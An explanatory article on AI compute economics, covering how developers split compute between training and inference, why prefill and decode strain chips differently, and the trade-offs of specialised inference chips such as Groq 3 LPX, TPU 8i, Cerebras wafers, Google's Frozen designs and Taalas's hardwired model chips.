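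If every developer reached the limit at the same time, nobody could win customers by training more. Patel concluded that profits would disappear, because a company can charge only for being better than the alternatives. Amodei disagreed. He expects an industry of three or four companies, like cloud computing, in which high entry costs and differences between models keep prices above cost. But entry costs would protect those companies much less if free models reached the same limit. In that case, a plateau would reduce both the share of compute used for training and the revenue from inference, and developers might have little profitable use for the chips they no longer needed for training.

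### What developers actually do

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate comes from documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September, so it includes a projection for the last few months. Epoch AI later reported that by 2025 the company was dividing its compute roughly evenly between the two.

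Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up 80% in a year. Inference grew faster, so training's share fell. A falling training share is therefore weak evidence that a company has lost faith in better models, since a rush of new customers has the same effect.

Epoch AI bases its tentative 2025 figures for Anthropic on press reports. It has firmer figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

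| Developer and period | Research and training compute | Inference compute | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion | roughly the same | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

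Z.ai used 95% of its compute for training, the share that Amodei ruled out. It had only $27 million of revenue in those six months, so it could hardly have had enough demand to use much more of its compute for inference. This fits Amodei's claim that demand sets the split, and it suggests that the moderate training share he described applies better to established companies than to new ones.

Anthropic's IPO filing has the newest figures. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of the compute went to research and development, and an estimated one-third or less served customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). So Anthropic was still devoting most of its compute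 to better models after a year of extraordinary growth in demand.

These numbers probably overstate the training share, because they leave out the inference that cloud companies run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including it would have added roughly 25% to each company's compute in 2025, which would lower OpenAI's training share from 50% to 40%. If the same adjustment applied to Anthropic's bill for early 2026, research would still take about half of the total, and each dollar spent on inference would bring in at least $3, as in Amodei's example.

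Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter, up from 48% in the previous quarter. Dina reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72, which is still better than the $1.50 in Amodei's toy model. This figure would fall if Anthropic had bought more compute than customers wanted and used the excess for research. But it would also fall if compute had become more expensive, and the premium on short-term commitments accounts for at least part of the drop.

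There is less evidence about Google. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes inference for companies that use Gemini and chips that customers rent for their own work. The other half is split between Google DeepMind and uses such as recommender systems, according to Epoch AI. Both halves include training and inference, so these figures don't show Google's training share.

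In the formula, a share of about half requires a g of about 1, which is a lot to expect from customers alone. Fear of rivals and an expectation of much larger gains later probably explain some of it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing presents "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of its plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A developer that believes this would keep training even if its customers were happy with its current models.

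### Inference inside training

Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research, generating synthetic data and similar work. Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another, so producing it is inference, even though it counts as research in the accounts.

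Reinforcement learning mixes the two even more closely, because the model has to produce the material it learns from:

1. The developer gives the model a problem, such as a piece of code to repair.
2. The model writes several attempts, often with long chains of reasoning.
3. A program or another model scores them.
4. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the process starts again.

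The second step is the same kind of calculation that serves a paying customer. As a rule of thumb, writing a token takes about two operations for each weight in the model, and learning from it takes about six. If the model learns from everything it writes, a quarter of the operations are inference. If the developer keeps only one attempt in ten for the fourth step, inference rises to 77% of operations, excluding those used by any model that scores the attempts.

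AI agents that carry out research add more inference. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work took about 12% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. Some of that compute presumably ran the agents and some ran their experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Hardware buyers would find a breakdown of compute by type of calculation at least as useful as one by purpose.

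The two breakdowns could differ a lot. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that a leading company in 2027 would use about 20% of its compute to serve customers, 20% to generate synthetic data and 5–10% to run AI researchers. These uses are all inference, and they total 45–50% before counting any reinforcement learning. A company with a training share of 80% might therefore still want chips designed for inference in about half of its data centres.

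## Why do developers want separate chips for inference?

Running a model has two stages that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once, and in decode it generates the output one token at a time. GPUs can handle both, but Stratechery points out that much of their expensive fast memory sits idle during prefill, as do many of their arithmetic units during decode.

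### Why arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode

A chip keeps a model's weights in memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before it can calculate with them. It can move some weights while calculating with others, so a job takes about as long as the slower of the two steps.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates both times for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on an Nvidia GB200 rack.

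- The model has 1 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they fill 500 GB.
- The rack's 72 GPUs can together read 576 terabytes (TB) of memory a second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds.
- The GPUs can do 720 million billion low-precision operations a second. That is about 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so the arithmetic units sit idle unless they use each byte many times.

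Suppose a user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. All 8,000 input tokens are available at the start, so the chips can read each weight once and use it for every token that needs it. The arithmetic for this one prompt takes about 1 millisecond, roughly as long as reading the weights. If the chips process 100 of these prompts together, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds, while reading the weights and saving the results still takes less than 1 millisecond. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill on any busy rack.

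Decode is different because the model can't start on a token until it has chosen the one before. To write 1,000 tokens, the chips have to go through the weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at most half a millisecond per user. (A rack with only a few users has less to read, because Kimi K2.6 uses just 32 billion of its weights for any one token. But the choice of weights varies, and about 100 users between them need nearly all of them.)

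The model also has to refer back to every earlier token. To avoid reprocessing those tokens for every new one, the chips store some numbers about each of them in the KV cache. In Kimi K2.6 the cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt and 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token prompt. To generate each new token, the chips have to read the user's whole cache as well as the weights.

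### How batching helps

A GPU rack can serve many users at once, using each read of the weights for all of them. Engineers call this batching. It doesn't reduce cache reads, because each user has a separate cache.

The rack can also use its idle arithmetic units during decode to start on the next group's prompts. The time for a whole batch is then the larger of the total arithmetic time and the total memory time. For B users with the prompts and answers above, Epoch AI puts these at

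arithmetic time = 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 users.

| Users in the batch | Arithmetic time | Memory time | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 766 |
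| 2,000 | 3,000 ms | 1,869 ms | 667,000 | 333 |

Serving more users in each batch gets much more output from the same rack, up to 870 users. Beyond that, total output stays the same and everyone waits longer.

The threshold is approximate. Epoch AI gives the decode arithmetic as both 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per user, and the lower figure would raise the threshold to about 1,090 users. The threshold also assumes ideal speeds. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of a sister model, the GPUs achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated bandwidth. Those two corrections alone would move the threshold to roughly 4,500 users. Each decoding step also had a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds, so no user could get more than 200 steps a second, however small the batch. With these corrections, Epoch AI's estimate of the rack's maximum output falls from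 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

Longer prompts lower the threshold to 130 users at 25,000 tokens, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. That calculation assumes every request is new, but a coding agent sends mostly the same material at each turn, so a developer that keeps the cache can skip most of the prefill. Decode still has to read the entire cache for every token. Reading the caches of about 110 users, at 128,000 tokens each, takes as long as reading all of Kimi's weights. Agents are therefore likely to make memory the tighter limit.

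AI agents and longer prompts are already changing what the hardware has to do. Nvidia cites figures from OpenRouter, a model marketplace, showing that the average prompt has grown about fourfold and that one agent request uses 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat. SemiAnalysis, which runs the benchmark that Epoch AI used, has added a test based on real coding-agent traffic.

Software can relieve the memory limit without any new chip. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed and raises total output by 1.6 to 2 times. Kimi's designers also compressed its cache, which roughly tripled the arithmetic for attention.

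A GPU rack with the right number of users and the right mix of work wastes little of its capacity. Separate chips make the most sense where that mix is hard to achieve, or where customers will pay for faster answers than a large batch can deliver.

### What an inference chip changes

Designers can give chips for decode more memory bandwidth and less arithmetic capacity. They can also assign the two stages to different chips, each suited to its work. The table shows how much arithmetic several chips can do in the time they take to read one byte. The GB200 figures come from Epoch AI, those for Google's two chips from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), and those for Groq 3 from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference*.

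| Chip | Operations per second | Bandwidth | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t (training) | 12.6 million billion | 6.5 TB/s | 1,930 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 10 million billion | 8 TB/s | 1,250 |
| Google TPU 8i (inference) | 10.1 million billion | 8.6 TB/s | 1,170 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | 1.2 million billion | 150 TB/s | 8 |

The Groq figure is for 8-bit operations and the others are for 4-bit operations, which chips can typically do about twice as fast. Even if we halve the other figures to adjust for this, Groq 3 can do far fewer operations for each byte it reads. Google's inference chip is much closer to a GPU on this measure.

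### Nvidia and Groq

On Christmas Eve 2025, Nvidia struck a $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that makes inference chips, to license its technology and hire some of its people. 3dtested (2026) reports that Nvidia has already dropped one of its own designs from its plans in favor of Groq 3, the first chip to come out of the deal. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Groq 3 LPX, the system built around the chip, was in full production. The first customers are the cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave and the AI developer SpaceXAI, according to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*.

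GPUs keep weights in high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor. Groq 3 keeps them in SRAM, a type of memory on the chip itself that is much faster but takes up a lot of space. An LPX rack contains 256 of these chips with about half a gigabyte of SRAM each, or 128 GB in all. Nvidia lists the rack's total bandwidth as 40,000 TB a second, about 70 times that of the GB200 rack, but the GB200 rack holds about 100 times as much data.

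Kimi K2.6 would need four LPX racks for its weights alone. Those racks could read all the weights in about 3 microseconds, compared with 870 on the GB200 rack. At that speed, communication becomes a bigger problem than memory, because the chips have to combine their results after each calculation and every transfer takes time to set up. According to Nvidia, setting up transfers in small batches can take longer than the time saved by splitting the work.

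LPX avoids most of this delay by scheduling every calculation and transfer in advance, to the exact clock cycle. A compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips, sets this schedule before the model runs, so the chips don't have to check whether a link is free or another chip is ready. They can also send the first part of a result while they are still calculating the rest. A developer can still switch the rack to a new model by compiling that model for it.

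The testing company Artificial Analysis measured LPX at 3,431 output tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion weights, after a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The speed was almost the same after a prompt of 10,000 tokens. At this rate, a coding agent could write 5,000 tokens in 1.5 seconds, compared with 83 seconds at the 60 tokens a second that Nvidia considers typical of popular agents. But Gemma's weights fit easily into one rack, even at two bytes each. For a model with 2 trillion weights, Nvidia offers only a projection.

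The shortage of space gets worse once users arrive. With Kimi's 500 GB on four racks, about 12 GB would be left for caches, enough for around 40 users with 8,000 tokens each or two users with 128,000. The one GB200 rack has room for some 2,900 of the long caches. Nvidia therefore sells LPX as a partner for its newest GPU rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, and Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work:

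- The GPUs do the prefill and pass the cache to LPX, which does all the decoding.
- The GPUs keep the cache and do the attention calculations throughout, while LPX does the rest of each layer.
- LPX runs a small draft model and the GPUs run the large model that checks its guesses.

The second arrangement solves the cache problem but still requires enough LPX racks to hold most of the weights. The third needs very little LPX memory, so it should stay practical even if frontier models become many times larger.

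LPX is poorly suited to training large models. Training requires memory for the weights, the corrections being calculated for them, and a record of earlier corrections. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 1 trillion weights would need 16 TB, or the memory of 125 LPX racks, before storing any intermediate results. That many racks would also provide relatively little computing power. A buyer who wants to be able to train models would have to use the system's GPUs.

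### Google's two TPUs

Google introduced its eighth generation of TPUs in April 2026 as two chips, TPU 8t for pretraining and TPU 8i for inference. Compared with 8t, 8i has 20% less arithmetic throughput, 32% more bandwidth, a third more high-bandwidth memory and three times the SRAM. Gupta and Mugazambi say the additional SRAM lets the chip hold more of the KV cache, so its arithmetic units spend less time idle.

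The networks differ more than the chips. Google links up to 9,600 of the 8t chips in a grid, which suits training because most data travels between neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2.6, a token may need weights from almost any chip. In a grid of 1,024 chips, it might have to cross 16 links. The 8i network cuts this to seven but connects at most 1,152 chips. At the Hot Chips conference, Google said that mixture-of-experts models had made communication a bottleneck that more computing power could not fix, as ServeTheHome (2026) reported.

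A full group of 8i chips therefore has only about a tenth of the arithmetic capacity of a full group of 8t chips. Google has also removed the circuits that speed up lookups in huge tables, which matter for recommender systems. These are losses for a big pretraining run, but much smaller than LPX's. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, says that both chips can run various workloads, and Google also designed 8i for later stages of training. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as a chip for inference and reinforcement learning.

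Google has since added two more designs. TPU 8i Max doubles the arithmetic, SRAM and bandwidth of 8i, while 8tx is mainly for confidential inference but also suits small training jobs. Chips like these are hard to classify as training or inference chips, and a data centre full of TPU 8i could still contribute a lot to the next model.

### Amazon and Cerebras

Amazon pairs its own Trainium chips for prefill with Cerebras chips for decoding. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras turns the whole wafer into one. Its WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB a second. According to Stratechery, that is about 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100 GPU, with just over half the memory. Part of the difference is size, since one wafer takes the place of dozens of ordinary chips, but even for the same area of silicon, the WSE-3 has around 100 times the bandwidth.

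Cerebras chips can train models, but Stratechery considers them a poor choice for training because the connections between wafers are weak compared with Nvidia's, and large training runs depend on thousands of chips exchanging results. The wafers are also expensive because it is difficult to make one without too many faults, and Kimi K2.6 would need 12 of them to hold its weights. Amazon gives up little overall, because Trainium can also train models, and Amazon can use it for training again if demand for inference falls.

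### Which kind of inference?

A buyer who has decided on inference chips still has to guess what kind of inference customers will want. Stratechery argues that speed matters mostly when a person is waiting for an answer. Once agents work overnight without supervision, customers may prefer slower chips with a lot of cheap memory for the agents' long histories. On this view, fast SRAM chips will serve a fairly small market.

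Nvidia expects agents to need speed above all, and for some jobs it is probably right. An agent that must write 10 million tokens in sequence would take about 46 hours at 60 tokens a second and less than an hour at LPX's measured rate. That difference can be worth money even when no person is waiting for the output. But if the agent can split the job into 50 parallel parts, slower chips will do nearly as well. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance of arithmetic, bandwidth and memory capacity that agents need varies substantially with the task and the model's architecture. This favours a mixture of hardware over a large order of any one inference chip.

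### Does buying them imply belief in a plateau?

A developer can load new weights into any of these chips, so they can stay useful even if models keep improving. The buyer needs enough demand for inference over the chip's life, and better models could well increase that demand. Reinforcement learning also spends much of its time generating tokens (decode), so a developer may buy inference chips because it expects them to help improve its next model.

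The sellers' behaviour doesn't suggest a plateau either. Google announced its inference chip together with a training chip that, by its own figures, delivers up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as the previous generation. Google also says it can now connect more than a million TPUs for one training run. A company that expected models to stop improving would have little reason to build this much training capacity. It could also consider an inference chip with a particular model built into the circuits, as Taalas makes, instead of a flexible one.

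Larger models pose some risk for chips that rely on SRAM. If Kimi's successor had three times as many weights, it would need 12 LPX racks instead of four, but it would still fit into one GB200 rack with room to spare. The owner of an LPX system that holds whole models benefits if frontier models stop growing, but this doesn't require progress to plateau, because a model can improve a great deal without getting bigger.

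Google says it wants separate chips because of demand. Vahdat writes that the company foresaw several years ago that customers would need more inference, and that the rise of agents then convinced it to specialise its chips. Companies have an interest in describing demand for their products as strong, but the timing supports him, because Google had to start the design long before anyone knew how good the models of 2026 would be.

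### Are developers short of inference capacity?

If customers want more tokens than existing chips can produce, developers have a reason to buy inference chips whatever they believe about future models. In that case, a chip that produces more tokens with the same electricity and floor space is very valuable. LPX also avoids the shortage of high-bandwidth memory because it keeps its weights in SRAM. Avoiding that shortage doesn't explain the appeal of TPU 8i, which uses more high-bandwidth memory than its training counterpart.

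In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. It counted the 3.4 million sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The estimates ranged from 20 billion output tokens a second for 8,000-token prompts to 500 million for 128,000-token prompts. Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, but token use had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers.

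For the level of demand, Epoch AI imagined that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. That would take between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. If demand then grew tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would overtake supply after these intervals:

| Tokens per prompt | Supply, output tokens per second | Starting demand of 4 billion | Starting demand of 200 million |
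|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 18 months | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 4–5 months | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 500 million | already short | 10 months |

So the same two growth rates are consistent with either an immediate shortage or no shortage until 2030. The range would be wider if the table included the other 60% of the world's compute, or subtracted the chips developers use for training.

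The tenfold figure is also weaker evidence of a shortage than it appears, because it counts only tokens that companies processed, and their hardware limits that number. If use grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, companies must have had spare capacity, diverted chips from other work or moved customers to smaller, more efficient models. Epoch AI thinks efficient models probably made much of the growth possible, but acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens. Demand for large models at constant prices could therefore have grown much more slowly than total token use.

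Developers were almost certainly short of inference capacity in the first half of 2026. GPU rental prices rose early in the year, and Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. These are better signs of scarcity than Epoch AI's estimates, which can't show how large the shortage was. Epoch AI expected the shortage to make large models more expensive for those who need them and lead everyone else to use smaller ones.

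### Two estimates of supply growth

Epoch AI's later estimate was higher. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold a year for running AI agents and 2.6-fold a year for 8-bit arithmetic.

The estimates of 3.4 and 4.6 measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that growth accelerated. In May, Epoch AI projected two long-run trends, with arithmetic growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. A balanced workload needs both, so the slower trend eventually limits how fast performance can grow. The November estimate covers a single later year and applies specifically to agents, whose long contexts put most of the strain on memory and communication between chips. It uses a new index that accounts for both, as Li explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

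The average unit of arithmetic supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier (4.6 divided by 2.6). Some of that gain comes from better GPUs rather than dedicated inference chips. Each of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, for example, can read 22 TB a second, nearly three times as much as a GPU in the GB200 rack. A buyer may therefore get much of what an inference chip offers by waiting for the next general-purpose chip, which can also train models.

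With capacity growing 4.6-fold a year, tenfold growth in demand would widen the gap between them by a factor of 2.2 a year rather than 2.9. If demand for tokens from large models is growing only fivefold, capacity is nearly keeping up.

Supply could even outgrow demand. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If companies used a fifth of that compute to serve customers at current prices, they would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably fall long before the extra capacity sold out, and Li and Bye consider a glut of agents possible.

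A glut would do the most harm to owners of the most specialised inference chips. Developers could use idle GPUs to train the next model, and idle TPU 8i chips could at least do reinforcement learning. LPX racks could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but they would be of little use without other chips to train the model on those attempts.

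## How far does a model-specific chip bet on models standing still?

Inference chips from Google, Nvidia and Cerebras can all load a new model. A designer can give up that ability and build part of a model permanently into the circuits, so that the chip performs fewer steps and moves less data for each token. What the owner loses depends on which part the designer fixes, and Google has considered two quite different options.

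### Google's Frozen chips

In July 2026, The Information's *Google Plans New 'Frozen' Chip to Run Its AI Models* reported that Google was working on a server chip with the blueprint of its Gemini model built in. The report cited two people with direct knowledge of the project, informally called Frozen v2.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, Jeff Dean led the original Frozen design, which would have put Gemini's weights into the silicon. Google set it aside because a chip tied to one version of the model would have too short a life. That version could have been replaced before the chip was even in use. Dean has said that a new chip design might take two years to reach a data centre, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1 after about three months.

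Google's planned Frozen v2 chip would fix part of Gemini's architecture in hardware but leave the weights loadable. A TPU has to settle some details of each calculation as it runs, because it can run many different models. Frozen v2 would have some of those details set in its transistors. Google employees on the project estimate that it could produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of power as the newest TPUs. Google wants the chip mainly to relieve its shortage of compute and hopes to deploy it in 2028 at the earliest. It plans to make far fewer of them than TPUs and, as Tom's Hardware reports, sees this generation partly as a trial run for more specialised chips as model designs settle. Google has not decided how much of the architecture to fix. The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon* describes sales to other companies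 as unlikely, because the chip works only while Google keeps the same architecture.

The investment bank Morgan Stanley guesses that the chip will keep its data in on-chip SRAM, with limited production in 2027 and larger volumes in 2028, according to Zafar (2026) in *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon, ditching TSMC's CoWoS packaging*. Without separate memory, the chip would not need advanced packaging, which has been in short supply. Using SRAM fits the other details of the story, since it is rewritable and could hold new weights. But SRAM takes up a lot of space, as it does on the Groq and Cerebras chips, so a large Gemini model would have to be spread over many chips.

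Google has not confirmed any of this. A spokesperson told The Information that not every project goes into production, and described such exploration as "central to our full stack approach". The efficiency figure is a projection by people working on the chip, which does not yet exist, and seems to compare it with 2026 TPUs. Frozen v2's lead would shrink to between three and five times if TPUs became twice as efficient by 2028, and to between 1.5 and 2.5 times if they became four times as efficient.

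On 5 August, about two weeks after the report, Google announced that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, and that Google was investing in it (SiliconANGLE, *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves*, 2026). The company, Discovery Loop, builds AI that runs experiments and has since raised $1.2 billion (Stanciuc, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, 2026). Neither Google nor the press appears to have said whether Frozen v2 continues without him. His departure is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because Google had already replaced his design with a different one and wanted the chip for reasons that had little to do with him. Still, Google could cancel Frozen v2 fairly easily, since it is a trial project two years from deployment.

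### A whole model on one chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has built the kind of chip that Google decided against. It launched HC1 in February 2026 with all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B wired in. Meta had released that model 19 months earlier, in July 2024, and Ljubisa Bajic, Taalas's chief executive, conceded that it was "clearly not on the leading edge". Bajic explains in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas chose it because it was small and freely available.

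HC1 stores the weights in read-only memory next to the arithmetic circuits, so it never has to fetch them from a separate memory chip. It also has some SRAM for the KV cache. Taalas says HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternative, while costing a twentieth as much to build and using a tenth of the power. Those are the company's own measurements, taken with about 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A coding agent with a history of 100,000 tokens would need far more room for its cache, and HC1 has no high-bandwidth memory to hold it.

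To save space, Taalas stored most of the model's weights in 3 bits each and the rest in 6, which made the model's answers measurably worse than they were on a GPU. Taalas's second generation, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format to address this.

Taalas claims it can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months. According to the newsletter Turing Post, the factory makes nearly the whole chip, about 100 layers, the same way for every model, and only the last two metal layers determine the weights. A customer who wants a new model therefore needs new chips but not a new design.

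Owners can make smaller changes without replacing anything. HC1 supports low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model without touching its original weights. If W is a fixed grid of weights and x is the input to it, the chip calculates

output = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two much smaller grids held in rewritable memory. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter of rank 16 adds about 131,000 numbers to 16.8 million, or less than 1%. This is often enough to teach a model a company's preferred format or a narrow task. It can't turn Llama 3.1 8B into a model that reasons like the best ones of 2026.

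### The difficulty with large models

HC1 measures 815 square millimetres, almost the size of Nvidia's H100, and holds 8 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, so it would need 84 chips at the same density. Taalas says it would need 30, so the company must expect to fit nearly three times as many weights on each chip. Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon* reports that the 30-chip system reached 12,000 tokens a second per user, but it is safer to treat the number as a projection, because Turing Post describes a system of that size as something Taalas would still have to make.

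Each of the 30 chips would hold a different part of the model and would need its own version of the two metal layers. Bajic considers this annoying but fairly cheap. It would also complicate maintenance, because an operator would need spares of all 30 chips, whereas a faulty chip in a GPU rack can be replaced with any other of the same type.

Without a trick like Taalas's, the cost would be prohibitive. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) estimates what it would take to give each weight its own multiplying circuit in a model with about 120 billion 4-bit weights. Each circuit needs more than 200 transistors, so the model needs at least 24 trillion. They would fill over 200 chips, each requiring its own set of photomasks, the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon. The masks alone would cost $6 billion.

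The paper proposes a way around this. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so a circuit can add all the inputs that share a weight and then multiply each total once. For example, if the inputs 2, 5 and 1 all have a weight of 3, the circuit calculates 3 × 8 instead of three separate products. A unit with 2,880 inputs then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. The wiring alone determines which total each input is added to, so the designer could change the weights by changing a few metal layers and reuse most of the masks.

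The cost of even a cheap set of masks has to be spread over many chips. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates the costs for a hardwired model with 1.1 billion weights on an old, inexpensive manufacturing process. Each chip costs about $64 to make, and the masks cost $2–3 million regardless of how many chips are made. The masks add about $250 to the price of each chip in a run of 10,000, but only about $2.50 in a run of a million. A developer that replaces its model every few months has less time to sell or use a million copies of any one version.

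AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, evidently thinks hardwiring has some future. It agreed to buy Taalas on 6 August and plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). AMD hasn't said how it would divide the work, but one sensible arrangement would be to hardwire a small draft model for speculative decoding and have a large model running on the GPUs check its guesses. As the large model changed, the draft model would guess wrong more often, which would slow the system without making its answers worse. An ageing hardwired model would therefore do much less harm as a draft model than if customers depended on it directly.

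### How long does a cost advantage last?

Suppose that a hardwired chip answers questions at a tenth of what the same quality costs on ordinary hardware. The chip's cost stays where it is, while everyone else's keeps falling. If theirs falls by a factor of f each year, an initial advantage of A lasts for

t = ln A / ln f

years. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. That makes t equal to ln 10 / ln 13, or 0.9 years. A tenfold advantage is gone in about 11 months.

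The 11 months start on the day the designer fixes the weights, so they include the time needed to produce the chip. The table shows how this affects a workload that would cost $100 million a year at that day's prices, assuming steady demand and excluding the cost of designing the chip.

| Delay before the chip is running | Advantage on arrival | Time left | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10× | 11 months | $26 million |
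| 2 months | 6.5× | 9 months | $14 million |
| 6 months | 2.8× | 5 months | $3 million |
| 12 months | none, already dearer | none | none |

A delay cuts the saving by a much larger share than it cuts the chip's useful life, because the chip's advantage would have been largest in the months it misses. Even Taalas's two-month cycle loses almost half the saving. A conventional two-year development would leave the chip about 17 times as expensive as its competitors on arrival, so the first Frozen design could not have saved money unless Google had found a much quicker way to make it.

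Design costs are extra. With a two-month delay, a developer would recover $6 billion in mask costs only on a workload that cost about $42 billion a year to run on ordinary hardware. That is more than four times what OpenAI spent on inference in 2025.

Owners would still keep using the chips after 11 months, because a chip they have already paid for is worth running until the alternative costs less than its electricity and upkeep. If those make up a fifth of the chip's total cost, it stays in use for about 18 months. But in the later months it earns back less than its full cost, so buyers should not count on those months when deciding whether to buy.

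Bajic told EE Times that the idea assumes a customer will commit to one model for a year. He expects many won't, but some will. By this calculation, a tenfold advantage would last slightly less than a year, and the twentyfold saving that Taalas claims on construction would last 14 months if it applied to the whole cost.

### Which costs are falling?

The 13-fold rate is an average, and costs fall much faster for new abilities than for old ones. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a performance level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A tenfold advantage would last about six months at the first rate and 18 months at the second. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competition removes it. A frontier model is therefore the worst one to build into a chip. It would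 be much better to choose a model for an older ability with steady demand, such as transcribing speech or sorting customer complaints.

A developer also has to separate prices from costs, because competition can lower prices by cutting suppliers' margins without making the computation cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They attributed about threefold of it to better algorithms and the rest to competition and hardware. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the rate Epoch AI uses elsewhere, costs fall 3.9-fold a year and the tenfold advantage lasts 20 months. That is probably a better estimate than 11 months for a company like Google, which runs its own models on its own chips.

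All these estimates rely on benchmark scores, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A company that uses a model for one stable task cares whether a cheaper model can do that task, and may not care that it gets the same score on a physics exam. Switching models also takes some testing. Both factors would lengthen the chip's useful life somewhat.

### Frozen v2 needs a different calculation

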